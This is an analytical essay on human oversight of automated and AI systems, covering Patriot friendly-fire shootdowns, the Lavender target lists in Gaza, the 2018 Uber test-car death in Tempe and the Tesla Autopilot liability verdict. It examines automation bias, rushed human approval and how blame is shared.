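The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley's 2007 report for the Army, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement, but even a minute is little time to make enquiries through a relay.

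The Army had trained the crew to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The training had focused on generic threats and covered little about Iraq's weapons or how to recognise false alarms. The crew launched a missile, as the self-defence rules allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado.

The failed IFF query gave the crew weaker evidence than it seemed to, because the software had already used the lack of a reply to classify the aircraft. Anyone who took the lack of a reply as confirmation of the missile symbol was counting the same evidence twice.

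The crew could have waited, and the board believed that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training discouraged waiting, and if the missile had been real, the delay could have killed them.

### The F/A-18 and the F-16

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. Batteries stayed in automatic mode, but crews put their launchers on standby so that none could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

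Hawley's 2017 report describes how this safeguard failed. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none and locked on to a nearby F/A-18. Hawley's 2007 report had said that the system misclassified the aircraft itself, rather than a false track.

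The new procedure put a human decision before each launch, but the person making it did not realise it was the decision to fire.

An Army board of inquiry recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. The director's situation is close to what Elish means by a moral crumple zone, although the director did give the order that released the missile.

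Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that, in the F-16 incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked the American fighter, which attacked a radar in response. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the attackers believed the battery was an enemy missile system. Pilots could therefore misidentify a Patriot much as Patriot crews misidentified aircraft, which suggests that the problem extended beyond one weapon's software.

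### Software, communications, training and trust

The British defence minister Caplin (2004) presented the findings to Parliament and said that "no single cause was to blame". The board had listed eight contributory factors for the Tornado alone. Some of these factors mattered more than others, and comparing the two shootings helps to show which.

Missing communications and the faulty IFF explain much about the Tornado shootdown, but less about the F/A-18 shootdown. The board of inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the Tornado engagement, and the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. In the F/A-18 case, a false track could not have answered an IFF query, and the mistaken order came from battalion headquarters, which the crew that shot down the Tornado had trouble reaching.

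Classification errors contributed to both shootings. Operational tests before the war had already shown the Army that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked. Hawley found that software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and that information about it did not reach operator training. The developers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

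Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, points to an earlier cause, the way the military buys software. Contractors write much of it with little input from the soldiers who will use it, and operators often first try it when it is too late to change the basic design. An earlier Patriot failure illustrates this gap between developers and operators. In 1991, a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran left a battery unable to intercept a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew of the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart. Ding's explanation is compatible with that of Hawley, who also complains that the Pentagon fixes requirements early and tests late. It accounts for software that is badly matched to its users, but not for the Army's decision to train crews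 to trust it.

The British board called the crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", but the American board, which Hawley quotes, thought Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard" and criticised an emphasis on rote drills. Both findings can be true if the crew had met the Army's standard and that standard was poor. More of the same drills would have made the crew faster at firing but no better at spotting a false alarm.

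The doctrine of trust made the other weaknesses more dangerous. It suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. Two of the eleven American engagements destroyed friendly aircraft. The other nine were all against ballistic missiles, so the only target that an American crew engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, one of the two friendly aircraft.

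Hawley diagnosed automation bias in the crews but traced it to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. His point about those earlier decisions is more convincing than the diagnosis of bias, because the crew that shot down the Tornado, unlike the students in the simulator, had no correct gauge to ignore. McCarthy's (2013) MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, likewise starts from the principle that accidents can arise from how parts of a system interact, even when no single part has failed. The destruction of the F/A-18 fits that principle, since the launcher worked as its settings required.

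### Making the human decisions beforehand

Perhaps it was unrealistic to expect crews to check a target in the final seconds. A crew facing a real missile cannot send someone to look at it, and each second of hesitation makes an interception less likely. The automation also served its main purpose. By the Defense Science Board's count, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary when many missiles arrive at once, and that operators who supervise too closely can be overwhelmed.

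On this view, the useful human decisions come before the engagement. People can choose the operating mode, the classification criteria and the rules for opening fire, and they can plan routes that keep friendly aircraft away from the batteries. The Tornado case supports this, since people had settled most of the board's eight factors before the aircraft appeared on the radar. For example, the Tornado's route home did not account for where the Patriot batteries were, and a planner could have changed that hours earlier.

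One weakness of the argument is that rules set in advance usually differ by type of target. Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* notes that American rules allow a rapid response to ballistic missiles but are more complicated for aircraft, which move more slowly. The distinction is sensible, but a crew can apply the right rule only if the software has identified the target correctly. The software labelled the Tornado a missile, so the rules for missiles applied.

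Deciding in advance gives people time to think, but they still need to know how the system fails, and operators must understand the settings they inherit. Officials had years before the war to act on the test results and did not. The standby procedure was also a control set in advance, and it failed because the tactical director lost track of the batteries' mode.

The argument also does not excuse every hurried approval. It depends on a deadline that the enemy imposes, so it is much weaker when people are approving targets chosen in advance.

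### What the military changed

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A person outside the battery now had to approve any launch, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask. In his view, the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the order was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

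Britain began work on a radio check of its aircraft's IFF after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for fixing Mode 4, creating protected return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more control over Patriot.

The Army then added a setting called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With this setting, an operator must explicitly consent before the system engages a target, and no longer has to put launchers on standby to prevent an automatic launch. This removes the ambiguity that led to the F/A-18 being shot down, but it would have done little for the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down intended to fire. The Army also tested a battalion-level coordination centre to give the people deciding whether to fire a wider view of the airspace.

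Instructors also added situations like those of 2003 to training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley judged all these changes insufficient. Courses were not substantially longer, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley reported that when the Army tested a major software upgrade designed partly to fix the problems of 2003, simulated friendly-fire losses, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". In 2017 he wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

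Hawley's account is partly a defence of his own foresight. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and recalls an investigator telling him that the paper had predicted everything. But the later tests support his view that the Army had not solved the problem. He recommends that crews build deeper expertise through long practice on difficult cases. Even so, after 35 years with Patriot, he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" could mean for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon.

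## Target approval in Gaza and the Lavender system

According to Israeli intelligence officers, reviewers took about 20 seconds to approve each name on a list of suspected militants in Gaza. No incoming missile forced them to hurry, whereas the Patriot crews had about a minute at most to decide because they believed a missile was flying at them.

### What the officers described

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. His sources were six intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and had worked with AI-generated targets.

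They described Lavender as software that rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched surveillance data for other people who shared them. A book by the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 gives examples of such characteristics, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones frequently.

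In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence of the person's rank, find the address and confirm that the person was there. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, which meant tens of thousands of people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and judged about 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's output without examining the raw intelligence behind it. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people.

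The reviewer still had to confirm that the target was a man, since the militant groups have no women in their military wings. An officer the magazine calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day, and claimed to have had "zero added value as a human". Before a strike, the army also had to examine how many civilians were likely to die. The officers said that the army at first allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

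All of this is anonymous testimony. +972 shared the accounts with the *Guardian*, but Fortune (2024) could not verify them. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000, while the figure of 20 seconds seems to come from B. alone. The officers also differed about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others said the army began to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale at about that point. It is therefore unclear how many of the 37,000 people a reviewer considered or how many the army attacked.

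### The military's reply

The IDF, Israel's military, rejected this account in a long statement to the *Guardian*. The two versions differ on nearly every point that matters for oversight:

| | Officers' testimony | Military's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that rates how likely a person is to be a militant | A database for cross-referencing intelligence sources; the military uses no AI that predicts whether someone is a terrorist |
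| The names in it | Potential targets for bombing | Not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| The analyst's duty | Confirm that the target is male | Examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions |
| Civilian deaths | A fixed allowance for each junior militant | An individual assessment for each target |

The military also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Its spokesman Nadav Shoshani, quoted by SpaceWar, added that an intelligence officer and, in a separate process, a field commander must approve every target.

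Some of the disagreement may be only apparent, because the military mostly described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if practice departed from the rules. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. A database of militants can also work as a target list, since Israel, as SpaceWar points out, claims the right to attack any Hamas target.

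The denial about prediction is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. In a 2023 lecture, footage of which +972 obtained, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the colonel said, while stressing that people make the final decisions. The lecture supports the officers' account of what kind of tool the army had, but it does not show how carefully anyone reviewed the results. On that question, the public has only the conflicting accounts of the officers and the military.

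### What a 20-second check can catch

If the officers' figures are right, one person could review all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts.

With an error rate of 10%, about 3,700 of those names would be wrong. The reviewer could catch an error only if the person turned out to be a woman, so for men marked by mistake, the reviewer was a human token. If one in five of the wrongly marked people were women, the reviewer would catch 740 errors and miss 2,960. B. recalled that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, so the true share of women may have been lower.

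The 10% error rate is uncertain because officers disagreed about who counted as a Hamas operative. One officer who had worked with Lavender's developers said that the training data included civil defence workers. A reviewer who accepted the same loose definition would have marked some of those workers as correctly identified. The sample was probably large enough, since a random sample of 300 names would measure a 90% accuracy rate to within three or four percentage points.

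### Time, the question and the demand for targets

Three things weakened the check, and they need different remedies.

Nobody can establish in 20 seconds who has been using a phone. But the army had some control over the time available, because the shortage came largely from its decision to target so many low-ranking people at once. At half an hour per name, reviewing 37,000 names would have taken 18,500 hours, or about 23 days for a hundred analysts working eight-hour shifts. An officer who defended the practice said that "you don't want to invest manpower and time" in a junior militant.

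A reviewer whose only task was to establish the target's sex would have caught the same errors in an hour as B. did in 20 seconds. To catch the mistakes B. described, the reviewer would have had to check whether the person now carrying the phone was the person whose behaviour had led to the rating.

Officers were also under pressure to produce more targets. "They really shouted at us," B. recalled. On days without enough targets, officers lowered the rating at which a person qualified, and Lavender began to mark police and civil defence workers. Lowering a threshold adds the least certain cases. If the first 30,000 names were 90% correct and the next 7,000 only 60% correct, the list would grow by less than a quarter, but the number of wrong names would nearly double, from 3,000 to 5,800.

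If only one of these could change, I think it should be the question, because extra time is useless without a better one. The pressure for targets does more to explain why nobody asked a better question.

These reviewers also differ from the students in the flight simulator, who could have looked at a gauge but did not. The officers said the army told them to treat Lavender's output almost as an order, and knew that such a cursory check would not find the system's faults. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one of them said. Training against automation bias does little for people who have been told to follow the system's output.

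### Knowledge of AI and willingness to follow it

When reviewers are free to disagree with a machine, their knowledge of AI may affect how often they do. Horowitz and Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly or wholly obscured aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers estimated how the chance of switching after AI advice varied with a person's background in AI:

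| Measure of background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background in AI were the most willing to follow it. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a slight grasp of a subject overestimate their understanding. Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice.

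Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because changing a wrong answer to a right one is good judgement. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, so many had good reason to take advice. The overall switching rate of 23% also understates how persuasive the advice was. If the advice was right half the time, it agreed with participants' first answers in about half the rounds, so they switched in nearly half of the disagreements. Few participants had a strong background in AI, which makes the drop at the top of the scale less certain than the rise before it.

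Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. The experiment partly supports this, but it also implies that a short introductory course could make reliance worse. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* also treats over-reliance as the chief danger in human-machine military teams. Neither diagnosis fits Lavender very well, since B. knew the error rate and approved the names anyway because that was the procedure.

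### Later conflicts and American policy

Public evidence about human approval in the conflicts of 2025 and 2026 is less detailed than the Gaza testimony. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI plays a larger part in identifying targets and leaves people less time to intervene. The hearing followed the American operation against Iran that year, during which a deadly strike on a school drew attention to the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting. The warning does not establish whether AI selected the school or what any reviewer checked.

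In some cases there may be no approval to examine. Russian forces have reportedly used the V2U, a Russian munition from 2025, without operator control (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*).

American policy does not require a person to approve every strike. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase leaves open what level is appropriate and when the person must exercise judgment. In September 2025, 42 states backed the stronger phrase "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army publication.

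The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. A database that suggests names to an officer, who passes them to a pilot, could therefore fall outside it, even if the officer checks almost nothing. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring the suggestion of names within the rules.

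On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, one aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later, concerned that a hasty revision could shorten testing or curtail human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but in early December the 2023 text was still the published version.

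NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate defence bill that would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill would cover planning tools as well as weapons, but it does not define that judgement, so a reviewer who checks only the target's sex could arguably satisfy it.

AI suppliers have less room to set their own limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon now requires them to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

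### Whether a person should approve each strike

In *Programmed to Obey*, the legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue for human control even if autonomous weapons turn out to follow the law better than soldiers do. The law of war permits force against legitimate targets but does not require it, so a soldier who may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy can decide not to. They consider this freedom to hold back essential to human dignity and to humanity in war. A machine programmed to apply the law would lack it and would use force whenever the law allowed.

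A designer could program some restraint, for example by instructing a system never to strike junior militants at home. That might save many lives, but the rule would apply to a class of people, whereas Shany and Shereshevsky value a person's choice in the particular case. Their argument also requires more than B.'s check, which gave the reviewer no occasion to choose to spare a man who was a lawful target.

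In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics of these weapons idealise the human soldier. Fear, anger, fatigue and bias distort decisions in combat, and no training exercise can reproduce a real fear of death. Heller would allow an autonomous weapon only if it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would, and the state that wants to use it would have to prove that it does. Heller sees no good moral objection to a weapon that meets this standard and kills fewer civilians. Heller also thinks that showing mercy to lawful targets can have bad consequences, and that compassion in war comes with less admirable emotions.

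B.'s testimony partly supports this. After 7 October, B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". But B. also said the machine "did it coldly" and that this "made it easier", which is what many critics fear.

Heller's comparison is difficult to apply to Lavender because the officers gave an error rate for the software but none for the slower procedure it replaced. Even with a low error rate, a machine can cause great harm if it makes many more attacks possible. A 30% error rate across 50 commanders would produce 15 errors, while a 10% error rate across 37,000 people would produce 3,700. Heller also argues that machines can apply much of the law because it depends on visible facts, such as a uniform or a white flag. Lavender's ratings depended on inferences from phones and contacts, which are much less certain.

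Heller accepts that machines may take decades to match soldiers in dense urban fighting, or may never do so. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, similarly distinguishes combat in open sea or sky from close combat on the ground. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all led Ramos's Ranger platoon to the same suspected enemy position. Ramos authorised fire at what proved to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants a person to make such decisions, because they require judgement about intent, but would have welcomed AI that flagged contradictions in the evidence. The story is weak support for human judgement, since the human was wrong. It better supports using software to look for reasons not to fire, which is nearly the reverse of how the officers described Lavender.

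Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, would move human control to an earlier stage. In an example he wrote for West Point's Modern War Institute, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and an operator who sees one must judge it by its movements, timing and surroundings. Santoro argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a person, designers can build them into a model, and if they are not, an exhausted operator is unlikely to do better by intuition. He thinks commanders and designers should decide in advance, as a matter of policy, how many missed threats to accept in order to spare more civilians. Operators would then watch for failures across the whole system, such as a drift in the pattern of attacks, instead of judging individual targets. Responsibility would extend to engineers, buyers and senior leaders, depending on whether they made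 an honest mistake, were negligent or did wrong deliberately.

The proposal suits air defence, where a late override is often a guess. Santoro assumes an operator under extreme time pressure who has "no more information than the system itself possesses". Lavender's reviewers, by contrast, could have consulted the raw intelligence, and the army could have given them more time to do so.

The process the officers describe also resembles a bad version of Santoro's plan. The army measured the system's accuracy on a sample, accepted an error rate in advance, set limits on civilian deaths and largely stopped checking individual names. It then changed the threshold when targets ran short. Santoro could fairly reply that these were poor design decisions, but the army made them at the stage where Santoro wants to put most of the control. Monitoring could have worked there only if someone independent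 of the officers demanding targets had rechecked the system's accuracy after every change of threshold and had the authority to suspend the list.

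## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the car failed, which made her a human on the loop. She could see the road through the windscreen, and the steering and brakes worked. Unlike the Patriot crews and the officers who reviewed Lavender's names, she did not depend on the machine for information.

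### The last six seconds

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents. Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Software classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", then predicted its path.

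| Seconds before impact | The car's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes the classification to "other" | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes to bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes to "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes to bicycle, predicts a collision and begins a one-second pause | About to look up |
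| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as Vasquez takes the wheel | Steering left |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking across the road. It treated objects classified as "other" as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to continue along their lanes. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for pedestrians who did.

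Uber had added the one-second pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, so the car did not brake hard and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

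The pause did less harm than the late recognition of the danger. Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, and under that limit, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car only to between 30 and 35 mph.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. Dashcam video shows her for only about the last two seconds before the crash, but investigators who visited the site at night could see much better than the video suggests.

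Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for nearly 11 minutes, or 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input from her at that time.

### Why people watch reliable machines badly

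In Mackworth's vigilance experiments, which Bainbridge relied on, people watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported the rare double step. They missed more double steps as the session went on. Supervising a self-driving car is a similar task. Ordinary drivers soon notice when their attention drifts because they have to keep steering and adjusting their speed, but an operator usually doesn't notice because the car continues to drive well.

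Reliability makes this worse, as Endsley's automation conundrum implies. Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times with the car driving itself. If the car made a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 loops, about 93% of operators with that much experience would never have seen one.

Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that Uber's operators found it easier to concentrate in the early days, when the cars often did something alarming. Google had the same problem in 2013, when it let employees commute in self-driving prototypes and told them to watch the road. The employees typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept, and Google ended the trial within weeks. Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep* describes a later crash at Google's sister company, which had reduced its test crews from two people to one.

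An operator may not know how much attention they have lost. Adam Caplinger, who tested Uber's cars in Pittsburgh, reported himself for taking a photo at a red light on his first day alone. Managers then fired him after showing him video of himself typing on his phone once the car had started moving again, which he did not remember doing.

### The protections that Uber removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a British research centre's track tests with a dummy, the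 system also prevented the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on the braking conflict so that both systems could run together.

Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each test car. The one behind the wheel called out obstacles and signs, and the other checked on a laptop whether the software had detected them. The calls gave the person behind the wheel a reason to keep looking, and their colleague would have noticed if the calls stopped. In the flight simulator experiments, a second crew member made no difference, but that person had other work to do and no similar routine of calls and checks.

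Uber then moved the laptop work to a tablet and left one operator in each car, which let it put more cars on the road. Some employees told Wired that the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, though Uber denies that cost was a factor. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives urging them to restore the second operator.

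The remaining check on the operator's attention was a camera facing the driver's seat. Managers could review the video afterwards but rarely did, and usually only when someone reported a colleague. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators using phones and fired nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash, and Uber had given her a bonus for her performance in late 2017.

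Uber relied on the operator to make up for each gap in the software while removing the things that helped an operator stay alert. In a statement attached to the report, the Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, applied the term "automation complacency" to Uber as well as to Vasquez, because the company had dropped the second person when everything seemed to be going well.

### Can a camera restore attention?

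When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it installed a camera system that chimed and sent a report to a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. Such a system would probably have detected Vasquez's inattention in time. She looked away for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road more than 23 minutes before the crash, and seven of her glances away in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds.

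But a camera measures where someone is looking, and a person can watch the road without being ready to act. Trent Victor and colleagues tested this in 2018 in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, a set of test-track experiments with 76 drivers supervising a highly reliable automated car. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. When the car then failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag in its path, 21 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at it. The researchers concluded that these drivers had not understood they needed to act. Telling drivers about the system's limits beforehand did not prevent these crashes.

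Camera monitoring is therefore good at stopping operators from watching television, but it provides much weaker evidence that they will intervene. The NTSB concluded that Uber's new cameras and the return of the second operator only "begin" to address the failures of oversight. Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph and let the car brake in an emergency even when it could no longer avoid a collision. Both changes reduce the harm when an operator does not react.

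### Who took the blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager. The other factors the Board cited were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

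Visual Expert, a site that analyses accidents, argues that this finding contradicts the Board's own account of how badly people supervise automation. The two do not strictly contradict each other, because a failure can be both predictable and the immediate cause of a crash. The order of the causes still matters, since many people will remember only the first. The Board says it does not assign blame, but news reports of the criminal case quoted its conclusion about Vasquez.

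Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they asked Yavapai County to decide on charges. The Yavapai County Attorney replied that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). Uber settled with Herzberg's family, which avoided a civil case that could have set a precedent on liability (Fortune, 2018).

Vasquez was then the only defendant. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

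### Testing the moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from several well-known accidents and their press coverage. The operator can end up with the blame without anyone planning it, because the operator is the easiest person to identify and makes the last mistake, while the decisions that made that mistake likely are spread over many people and months. Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column by John Naughton, groups Vasquez with the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner.

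The legal outcome fits the description well. Uber stopped testing in Arizona and had to reform its programme, but only Vasquez received a criminal sentence.

Elish's term fits Vasquez's own conduct less well, because it covers people who had little power to prevent the failure, and she could have prevented it by braking. Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, she had causal power, and she would have had enough knowledge if she had looked at the road. Her self-control is more doubtful. The design of the job explains why an operator's mind would wander after the seventieth loop, but it is a weaker excuse for starting a television show before the drive, against a rule she knew.

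Her lawyers disputed that she was watching it. They said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, while she was looking at Uber's employee messaging program on a work phone on her knee. If so, more of the blame would fall on the company, for letting work messages distract her from the road. The lawyers' account conflicts with what she first told investigators, and because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested either version.

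What would have prevented the death is a separate question from who deserves blame for it. Replacing Vasquez with another lone operator might not have helped, since Uber had already caught 18 others on their phones even though it checked very little. Restoring the Volvo's own braking would probably have saved Herzberg whoever was in the seat, so the company's decisions mattered more for prevention. But blaming Uber does not require blaming Vasquez any less. She was responsible for her choice, and Uber was responsible for a system in which one distracted employee was enough to cause a death. Her plea to a lesser offence seems defensible, but the absence of any legal finding on the company is harder to defend.

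### Sharing liability between driver and manufacturer

Civil courts can divide responsibility by percentage, as a Florida jury did in 2025 in a case about Tesla's Autopilot. This driver-assistance system can steer and control speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo when he reached for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. On 1 August 2025, the jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla, according to *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Hanson Bridgett. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility. The award consisted of about $43 million in compensation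 and $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla maintains that driver error caused the crash (CBT News, *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*). Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

The case was still before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The Chamber, which supports Tesla, objects that the verdict would require companies to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages have no basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That does not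 follow by itself, because a company with a minority share of the responsibility can still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, though whether Tesla did is a separate question. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensation. If the compensation is taken as $43 million, the limit would be about $129 million.

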